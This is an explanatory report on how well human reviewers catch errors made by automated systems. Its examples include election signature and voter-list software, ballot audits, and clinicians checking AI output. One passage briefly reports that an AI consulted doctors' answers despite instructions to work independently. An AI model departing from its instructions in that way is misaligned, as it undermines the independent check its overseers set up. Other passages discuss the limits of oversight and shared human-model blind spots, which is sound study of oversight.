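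Officials could reduce both problems by asking only questions they can answer without taking a political side. They can check whether the chatbot gives the right voting date, whether the provider tested it with supporters of every party, whether anyone read the daily sample and whether the off switch works. The fairness of its account of an opponent's tax plan is better left to the opponent, journalists and, if the claim is defamatory, the courts. Much misleading persuasion would then escape official oversight, as it already does in speeches and leaflets.

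## Do election officials and voters catch machine errors?

Election officials can catch many machine errors if they have a separate record to check the output against and enough time to use it. Voters seldom notice when a machine changes the choices on their printed ballot. The evidence on officials is rougher than that on clinicians, because nobody appears to have planted errors in signature or voter-list software and counted how many the staff corrected. Most of the figures come instead from official audits, court cases and journalists' counts of what happened to real voters.

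Most of the machines are also simpler than a chatbot or a program that reads scans.

| Task | Machine | Is it AI? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing signatures on postal ballots | Software that scores how alike two signatures are | Often, since newer products use machine learning | Election staff, then the voter |
| Checking voter lists in India | Software that applies fixed rules to family records | No, though text recognition may have supplied some of the data | Election officials, then judges |
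| Checking voter lists in the US | Software that matches government databases | No | County clerks, then the voter |
| Printing a voter's choices | A touchscreen computer with a printer | No | The voter |
| Counting ballots | A scanner that detects marks or reads codes | Normally no | Audit teams |

### Signatures on postal ballots

In many American states, postal voters sign the return envelope and the election office compares the signature with earlier ones on file. Some counties use software for the first comparison. It finds the signature in an image of the envelope, measures features such as slant, proportions and stroke shape, and scores how closely the signature matches those on file. The county chooses a cut-off score. Signatures that score above it may pass without anyone looking at them, while those that score below it go to a clerk.

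California's election code lets software accept a signature but not reject one. An official must look at any mismatch, starting from the presumption that the voter signed. The county can reject the ballot only if two officials agree, beyond reasonable doubt, that the signature differs in multiple, significant and obvious respects from every signature on file. In Colorado, a signature that fails the first check goes to two election judges (temporary election workers) from different parties, and both must agree that it doesn't match.

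As with the American laws on insurance refusals, these rules require human review mainly for the outcome that could harm the individual.

*Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (Kam et al., 2001) tested how well people verify signatures without software. Professional examiners and laypeople were given six signatures by one writer and asked which of six other signatures were also genuine. Laypeople called a genuine signature false in 26.1% of cases, compared with 7.05% for the professionals, and accepted a false one in 6.47% of cases, compared with 0.49%. The laypeople's results did not differ significantly across three payment schemes meant to motivate them, which suggests that they lacked skill more than effort.

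Rejecting genuine signatures is a bigger problem in an election than accepting forged ones, because forgeries are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 envelopes have a forged signature. Reviewers with the laypeople's error rates would accept about one forgery and reject about 2,600 genuine ballots.

Real election offices reject far fewer. In the 2020 general election, they rejected about 0.8% of returned postal ballots, roughly a third of them because of the signature, according to the US Election Assistance Commission's survey. Staff evidently give voters the benefit of the doubt, so they may accept more forgeries than the laypeople in the experiment did, but the number of accepted forgeries can't be worked out from the rejection rate.

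The remaining rejections are also uneven across groups. A 2022 report by Washington's state auditor found that in the 2020 general election, counties rejected Black voters' ballots at about four times the rate of white voters' ballots. Rates were also higher for other minorities and for young people, and they varied between counties. The auditor's staff rechecked a sample of signatures and found no evidence of bias in the counties' decisions. That makes deliberate discrimination less likely, but it doesn't explain the gap. A rule that treats every pair of signatures alike can still wrongly reject more ballots from people whose signatures vary more or who have fewer signatures on file.

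Voters are unusually well placed to correct this kind of error, because they know whether they signed the envelope. Colorado counties must write to a voter within three days of confirming a signature mismatch, and no later than two days after election day. The voter has until eight days after the election to "cure" the ballot, as Americans call it, by confirming that it is theirs and providing a copy of identification, which they can do by text message. Californians can cure a ballot by returning a signed statement.

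Curing helps only voters who receive the message in time and answer it. If a voter doesn't reply, the county rejects the ballot, although silence is weak evidence of forgery. An office that counted only cured ballots as software errors would therefore underestimate the number of lawful voters whose ballots it had rejected.

### West Bengal: six million cases in about six weeks

India's Election Commission introduced new software in late 2025, partway through a revision of its voter lists known as the Special Intensive Revision. Voters could stay on the list without submitting documents if they showed that they or a relative had been on the list about 20 years earlier. The software looked for "logical discrepancies" in those links. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative news organisation, it flagged a voter if:

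- more than six voters claimed a link to the same ancestor;
- the voter was less than 15 or more than 45 years younger than a parent;
- the voter was less than 40 years younger than a grandparent;
- the relative's name did not match the old list;
- the voter's recorded gender did not fit their name.

A large family could break the first rule even if no one had lied. Spelling also caused problems. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* describes a lawyer whose son came under review because "Banerjee" and "Bandopadhyay", two forms of the same surname, were confused.

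By mid-December 2025 the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17% of the electorate) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). A fault in the software's rules or data is a more likely explanation for the Madhya Pradesh figure than real problems with that many voters. A senior election official told the Collective that nobody knew whether the digital copies of the old lists were 95% accurate or 60%.

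The first human check was weak. The Election Commission told local officials to "apply their minds" to each case before summoning a voter, but gave them no written rules on what evidence would settle a doubt. In another investigation, The Reporters' Collective found that officials had printed and signed the notices in bulk. Officials had too many flags to filter out the minor ones.

On 19 January 2026, India's Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the names of flagged voters and let them submit documents, according to News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026). On 20 February, it transferred the decisions from election officials to judges. Four days later, it learned that 250 judges had about five million cases between them. Supreme Court Observer's *SC suggests deploying judicial officers from Jharkhand and Orissa* reports that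 the work would take 80 days even if each judge decided 250 cases a day. The state election was two months away.

The court responded by adding judges, bringing their number to over 700, according to the news report *40% of Adjudicated Cases Found Excludable, Total Deletions Near 77 Lakh*. By the end of March they were deciding 175,000 to 200,000 cases a day (Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals For Voter Revision*). That is 250 to 285 cases per judge, or a little over two minutes per case in a ten-hour day.

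The judges finished in early April. Of about six million flagged voters, they kept 3.27 million on the list and removed 2.72 million, according to ThePrint's *Nearly 91 lakh names deleted from Bengal electoral rolls after SIR exercise* (2026). They overturned about 55% of the flags they reviewed, so they were not automatically approving the software's output.

It is much less clear whether they removed the right people. Supreme Court judge Joymalya Bagchi said 70% accuracy would be excellent for anyone checking 1,000 documents a day, according to Scroll's *EC deviated from SIR process by introducing ‘logical discrepancy’ category, observes SC*. He was arguing for a strong appeals system, and the 70% was not a measurement. But if it were correct, the judges who decided the six million cases would have got 1.8 million of them wrong.

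The Wire (2026) classified the surnames on the published lists of people the judges removed and estimated that 70% were Muslim, compared with 24% of the state's electorate. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, but classification errors are unlikely to account for a gap that large. As in Washington, the figures don't show whether the gap came from the rules, the old records or the reviewers.

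The court had ordered an appeals system in March, which led to 19 tribunals of former senior judges who could see the recorded reasons for each decision. But on 13 April it refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April, so most of those wrongly removed could regain their vote only for later elections, even if their appeals succeeded.

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 of 3.8 million appeals, and 91% of those decisions left the voter on the list (Bar and Bench's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (2026)). The Wire explains that this figure includes cases in which somebody challenged a voter's inclusion and lost, so it does not mean that the judges had made mistakes in 91% of removals. By mid-May the tribunals had allowed 4,043 of 6,581 appeals, or 61% (ThePrint's *Tribunals dispose of 6,581 appeals so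 far* (2026)), but those early cases were few and may have been unusual.

The Election Commission told the court in September that excluded voters had filed 2.2 million of the appeals (Jain, 2026, *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*). At the tribunals' early pace of about 550 decisions a day, those appeals alone would take nearly 11 years. On 23 November the court ordered more tribunals and told them to hear excluded voters' appeals first (Roy, *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*). The court has not yet decided whether the "logical discrepancy" category is lawful.

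### American citizens flagged as non-citizens

The US Department of Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which public agencies long used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states check their whole voter lists at once. The main weakness is outdated information, because many immigrants receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records may never be updated.

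Texas checked more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that SAVE had flagged 2,724 as potential non-citizens. State officials sent the names to the counties without checking them first. Many counties wrote to the voters asking for proof of citizenship, and generally cancelled the registration of anyone who did not reply within 30 days. A wrongly flagged citizen could therefore lose their registration without any official having concluded that the flag was right.

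State officials in Missouri told counties to suspend flagged voters while the state checked the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked at the registration forms first. The second person on her list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and one of her own staff had initialled the form. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, collected results from counties in both states.

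| County | Voters flagged | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | At least 12 |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | At least 11 |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 no longer flagged after the state revised its list in January 2026 |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 no longer flagged after the same revision |

In the 97 Texas counties that supplied data, more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens. The true share may be higher, because some people who never answered the letter may also be citizens. The software also caught human errors. In Denton County, 14 of the 84 flagged voters had truthfully stated on their forms that they were not citizens, but election staff had registered them anyway.

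Clerks caught SAVE's mistakes mainly by consulting better records. The most useful ones in Texas were at the state's driver-licensing agency, which keeps copies of people's citizenship documents. The secretary of state's office did not ask the agency to check the 2,724 names until May 2026, about six months after sending out the lists, and the check took six weeks. The Texas Tribune later reported that the state had told counties to reinstate the citizens it had found, but nobody could say how many had lost their registration.

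The courts have dealt mostly with privacy, not accuracy. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system because it broke laws on handling personal data. The Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continues, with three justices dissenting, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The majority noted that although federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, officials can still investigate individual voters during that period.

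By then SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300. The government has not published an error rate. With so few flags, careful review should have been much easier than in West Bengal. Texas had an average of about 11 flagged voters per county, so volume probably doesn't explain why the state failed to check them first.

### Do voters check their printed ballots?

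Some American voters make their choices on a touchscreen called a ballot-marking device. It prints a paper ballot, which the voter is supposed to read before putting it into a scanner. If faulty or hacked software prints the wrong candidate, the voter may be the only person who can detect the error.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in Michigan with 241 participants. They programmed real voting machines to change one choice on every printed ballot. Without extra prompting, only 40% of participants looked at the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

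A sign telling people to check their ballots did not noticeably help. A spoken reminder worked better if the poll worker gave it after the ballot had printed, when the participant had something to check. The largest improvement came from giving people a written list of candidates to vote for and reminding them to compare it with the printout. Most participants who received both reported the change. Real voters can bring their own lists, but this would protect an election only if many more of them did so.

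The 6.6% figure matters most in a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote and one candidate should win by 50,500 to 49,500. A hacker needs to switch just over 500 votes to change the winner. If 6.6% of the affected voters complained, poll workers across the area would receive roughly 33 complaints. They could easily attribute those to voters' own mistakes, because a voter cannot prove which name they touched on the screen.

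Later research suggests that voters miss errors mainly because they don't look at the printout. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports an experiment with 108 participants that also changed choices on printed ballots. Only about 18% of participants noticed, but 76% of those who examined the printout did. In a study for Georgia's secretary of state, University of Georgia researchers watched voters in the 2020 election. About half did not check their ballots at all, and only about a fifth looked for more than five seconds.

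Voters who check the names on paper are better at catching errors than many of the doctors in the medical experiments. Their task is easier because they only need to compare each name with a choice they made a few minutes earlier. A long ballot makes this harder, since few people remember whom they chose for every minor office.

### Risk-limiting audits

Ballot counting falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list because voters aren't directly exposed to the output, but it has one of the best-designed human checks of any automated task, the risk-limiting audit. In these audits, people check a sample of ballots by hand, with a set minimum chance of correcting the election result if it is wrong. Colorado began using them statewide in 2017.

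Suppose scanners counted 100,000 ballots and reported that one candidate won by 51,000 to 49,000, a margin of 2%. A ballot-comparison audit, which checks individual ballots against the scanner's record of each one, would go as follows:

1. Officials check that they have all the paper ballots, that the number in each box agrees with their records, and that nobody has tampered with the boxes.
2. They fix the scanner's record of every ballot, so that nobody can alter it once the audit begins.
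3. They set a risk limit, normally before the election. With a limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of getting through the audit.
4. They choose ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start a random number generator.
5. A team, usually with members from different parties, finds each chosen ballot and reads it by eye. The audit compares that reading with the scanner's.
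6. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise the team draws more ballots, and if necessary it counts all of them by hand. The full hand count then replaces the scanner's result.

The sample can be small because it takes many misread ballots to produce the wrong winner. In this example, the reported margin is 2,000 votes. A misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the scanner records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the reported winner actually lost or tied, the scanners must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. Each randomly chosen ballot then has at most a 99% chance of matching its record. The chance that 299 such ballots all match is at most 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%.

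Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits*, use a slightly larger sample, so that a few discrepancies do not force a full hand count. They write the margin as m, the difference in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The risk limit is α, and γ is a factor of 1.03905 that enlarges the sample by about 4%. Each ballot that matches multiplies the remaining risk by 1 − m/(2γ). If there are no discrepancies, the risk falls to the limit after about this many ballots:

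n ≈ 2γ ln(1/α) / m

With a 5% risk limit and a 2% margin, the formula gives 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.02, or about 311 ballots. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit starts from 4.8/m, which is the same formula with α = 0.10.

| Margin | Ballots needed at 5% risk | Ballots needed at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 48 |
| 2% | 311 | 239 |
| 1% | 623 | 479 |
| 0.1% | 6,225 | 4,785 |

The formula does not include the number of voters, so a 2% margin needs about 311 ballots whether 100,000 people voted or ten million. The sample grows if the audit finds discrepancies that favoured the reported winner. With a 2% margin, finding one ballot that the voter left blank but the scanner counted for the winner adds about 70 ballots, and finding one vote for the loser that the scanner counted for the winner adds about 340.

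The guarantee depends on three things. Without a trustworthy paper record, the team might be comparing the scanner's output with forged or incomplete ballots. Without random selection, a cheat could alter only the ballots that nobody would check. Without a rule for expanding the audit, officials could find a worrying number of errors and still declare the same winner.

Voters' poor checking matters for the first condition. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*, point out that an audit can show only whether the machines counted the paper correctly. If a device prints the wrong name and the voter misses it, the audit team will read the same wrong name and record a match. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, though voters can still make mistakes on them.

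### Why hospitals can rarely offer the same guarantee

An election audit only needs to confirm the winner, so it can tolerate errors that do not change the result, but in medicine every error affects a patient. If scanners misread 300 ballots in the election above, the winner would stay the same and the audit could rightly stop. But if a program reviewed 100,000 medical scans and wrongly cleared 300 that showed cancer, 300 patients would go without treatment, and a random sample of 311 scans would have about a 39% chance of including none of the misread ones.

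A doctor who drew one of those scans in a sample might also miss the cancer. Ballots are usually easy to read, and people from rival parties can agree on how to read them. A scan is also a permanent record, but the right reading may depend on a biopsy, later symptoms or the opinion of a panel whose members disagree. The audit's calculations are valid only if the person checking can recognise an error in the sample, and the experiments on clinicians suggest that they often could not.

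Escalation is also harder in hospitals than in elections. Election officials can hold back the final result until they have counted every ballot, so the loser never takes office. A hospital that found too many errors in last month's scans could reread all of them, but some patients would already have lost a month of treatment.

Laboratory slides are more like ballots because a second person can examine the same tissue. American laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears their staff judged negative, including some from high-risk patients. This can reveal a careless reader or a faulty process. But the chance of finding a particular woman's missed cancer is unknown, since up to 90% of negative slides may get no second look and the second reader can also be wrong.

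## When does adding a reviewer reduce errors?

Reviewers correct some wrong outputs, but they also change some that were right. Whether a reviewer reduces errors overall depends on how often the machine is wrong and on how often the reviewer makes each kind of change.

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. Assume that every catch produces the right answer and every false override a wrong one. Without review, the share of wrong results is e. With review, it is the share of errors the reviewer missed plus the share she introduced:

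(1 − c) × e + f × (1 − e)

This is smaller than e only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct results, she adds 19 errors. After 1,000 reviews, there are 49 errors, one fewer than the program made alone.

A better program might get only ten of 1,000 results wrong. The same reviewer would correct four of those errors but wrongly change 2% of the 990 correct results, or about 20. The total number of errors would rise from ten to about 26.

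Rearranging the condition shows that review breaks even when the machine's error rate is f / (c + f). For this reviewer, that is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. If the machine is wrong less often than that, she adds more errors than she removes.

The table applies the formula to clinicians whose rates researchers have measured.

| Study | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate | AI's error rate in the study | Errors after review, compared with AI alone |
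|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 33.7% | 10.4% | 24% | 12.5% | More |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% | 30%, planted | Slightly fewer |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues: larynx cancers | 60% | About 6% | About 9% | 15% | Fewer |

A useful product should be wrong less often than any of these break-even rates. In the randomised trial of lung pathology software, for example, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. A reviewer who caught 40% of those errors would reduce the total only if she wrongly changed fewer than about 0.9% of the correct results. But reviewers who seldom see an error may object less often, and so both catch fewer errors and wrongly change fewer correct results. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on break-even figures from experiments with many errors.

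Reviewers also have to act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but rarely revised their own ratings. Disagreement that doesn't lead to a change doesn't count towards c.

### When some errors matter more than others

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done w times as much harm as each one she introduces, review reduces harm when w × c × e > f × (1 − e). With the better program, she corrects four errors and adds about 20, so review reduces harm if w is more than about five. It would easily be that high if the four were missed cancers and the 20 were unnecessary follow-up scans.

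It helps to apply the condition separately to each kind of output. Suppose software reads 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. It flags 500, including 50 of the cancers, and clears the other 9,500, including ten cancers. The same reviewer would have these effects:

| Output reviewed | Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged mammograms | 90% | 180 false alarms | 1 dismissed cancer |
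| 9,500 cleared mammograms | 0.1% | 4 missed cancers | About 190 needless recalls |

Reviewing flagged mammograms and reviewing cleared ones both reduce harm if missing a cancer is between about 47 and 180 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Below that range, only reviewing flagged mammograms reduces harm, and above it, only reviewing cleared ones does. The American laws that require a clinician only for refusals of care similarly distinguish between outputs.

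### Why catch rates fall

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these cases over nine months so that about 1% of the mammograms in the clinic showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

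The settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms there, though this could be due to chance. The experiment studied rare cancers, not rare machine errors, but a reviewer looking for a system's occasional mistake faces a similar task.

Adding reviewers may not reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed even more. A majority vote will usually be wrong if each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

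Reviewers also need enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. If 2,000 ballot envelopes need two minutes each, an election office needs about 67 hours of clerks' time. If it has only 40 hours, the clerks must either skip some envelopes or spend an average of 72 seconds on each.

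*Flow-by-Flow* cites field research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had presumably become more experienced, which makes lack of time a more convincing explanation for the change. Experiments with automated advice are less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite some in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

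*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to rely more on advice from systems they had seen to be more accurate. This is usually sensible, since checking a system that is nearly always right is rarely worth the effort. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a model in which people who check less as a machine improves can let through as many errors as before. For example, if a system's errors fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000 outputs while the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to zero, 10 errors per 1,000 get through in both cases. A hospital that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would see the number fall from 40 to zero and might conclude that the system had become perfect.

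People also find advice more convincing when it fits what they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI advice that agreed with people's first judgement raised their certainty more than other advice did. That is dangerous when the person and the AI are both wrong, as in the 44 decisions where physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study shared the AI's error and never corrected it. Those decisions don't prove that the agreement misled the physicians, because, as *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) points out, people who ignored the advice could produce the same pattern.

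The physicians may have lacked the knowledge to answer, in which case they and the AI shared a blind spot. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured such overlaps with 416 raters and 3,957 items, in tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three raters were wrong on 37.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the items, but both were wrong on 22%.

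The committees, working alone, were right on only 37% of the items the model got wrong, which suggests that reviewers may be able to catch only a limited share of a model's errors. When raters also saw three possible answers from the model, that figure fell to 21%. They did better on the items the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the loss.

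Developers can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices, so training may make shared blind spots worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a system learns from human judgements, its remaining errors will resemble those that people miss.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A reviewer can catch a machine's errors only if she still has the skill to find them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of this skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

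The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

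The date of the examination determined which patients had AI, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, although the fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change noticeably.

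In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but preferred to call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise a task less when a tool reliably does it and turn their attention to other tasks. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a published reply, three of the study's authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for properly designed trials.

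A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

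The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital planning to stop using the software, but not one that expects its doctors to catch errors made by software they use every week. Neither study directly measured how well doctors catch such errors, because both counted what doctors found without AI.

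### What happens when people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early survey of human-AI combinations, suggests that the person often makes a good system worse. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results on different scales could be combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

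People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two results from experiments that used the same design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

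The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which many oversight rules also require.

Results vary widely around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022–23 alone. Later evidence does not support reading this as a sign that newer AI was easier to work with. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier survey. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments didn't test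 the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

People may do better when they can work with the AI from the start. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who solved problems interactively with AI improved by 16–24 percentage points, even on problems the AI could not solve alone. But in a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the teams gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. A clerk who receives a finished "mismatch" mark is closer to the position of those teams.

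The experiments may also underestimate what reviewers could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 survey and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave this feedback.

### Should an accurate system decide alone?

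If a system's error rate is below the break-even rate, and its errors are no more harmful than the reviewer's, removing the reviewer reduces harm and frees her to do other work. The case for removing the reviewer is strongest for routine tasks where somebody has measured all three rates, and it will apply to more tasks as AI improves. A hospital would need a reason other than accuracy to keep a reviewer who made results worse.

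Accountability is one reason to have a person review results, because patients need someone who can answer for a mistake. But that doesn't mean a person must approve every result. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* doubts that clinicians advised by AI will always really make the decision, since hospitals can reduce automation bias but not reliably remove it. As its title suggests, patients could instead be compensated without having to prove fault. The hospital could also answer for the system it chose to use. Either would be more honest than blaming a doctor who had little chance of catching the error, though neither would let patients put their case to a person.

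A second reply is that a program with a low average error rate can still have a high one in unusual cases. Suppose six of the better program's ten errors per 1,000 scans occur among 50 patients with rare anatomy. If the reviewer checks only those 50 scans, she corrects 2.4 errors and adds 0.9 on average, so the total falls to about 8.5. If she checks all 1,000, it rises to about 26. The high error rate in unusual cases is therefore a reason to review those cases rather than every scan.

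The case for having people review unusual cases assumes that somebody can identify those cases and that people handle them well, but neither is certain. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study that tested human-AI teams on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, the teams did no better than the AI alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

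The most serious objection is correlated failure. A faulty update could cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses the software, whereas a careless doctor harms only her own patients. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, warned in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that an unsupervised system could make its mistakes "at a massive scale". A past error rate of 1% is little assurance against a new fault. This is a strong argument for having people who watch for changes and can stop the system, but they can do that without approving each output.

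A hospital might instead use a second AI as the reviewer. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25%. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that the overlap can be as large as the better system's whole error rate. With an overlap of 5% in this example, the second system would catch none of the first system's errors.

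Current models' errors overlap considerably. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two models but 0.41 between people and a model. A human reviewer can therefore catch errors that a second model would miss, even if she is less accurate.

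The advantage of a second reviewer shrinks if either reviewer sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a clinician and a language model each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first and in 48% when it answered second.

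## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Reviewers are less likely to follow wrong advice if they judge each case themselves before seeing the AI's advice, and showing them how reliable the advice is seems to help too. But no remedy tested so far makes reviewers reliable, and several take extra time or lead reviewers to reject more good advice.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

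The radiologist's software could hide its box until she has marked the scan herself. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and Green both cite experiments in which it helped.

Answering before seeing the AI's output gives only partial protection. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

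*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a version that would suit signature checks. Participants compared faces, and in one condition the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs. They followed this advice less than advice that always appeared. When the AI was wrong, participants were right at first in 74% of cases and kept their answer in 84% of those, so they caught about 62% of the AI's errors. When the AI was right, they disagreed in 11% of cases and refused to switch in 41% of those, so they wrongly overrode about 4% of its correct answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing the advice. The design also can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because no warning appears.

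Reviewers who judge a case before consulting the AI can also benefit less from good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI its answers for comparison and could revise them. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI averaged 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better than the AI-second group. It also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case against 688.

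The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored 87–90%, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. The trial therefore can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The transcripts suggested that the AI relied on the doctors' answers despite instructions to work independently, so a hospital that wants two separate opinions should not let the doctor or the AI see the other's answer until both have finished.

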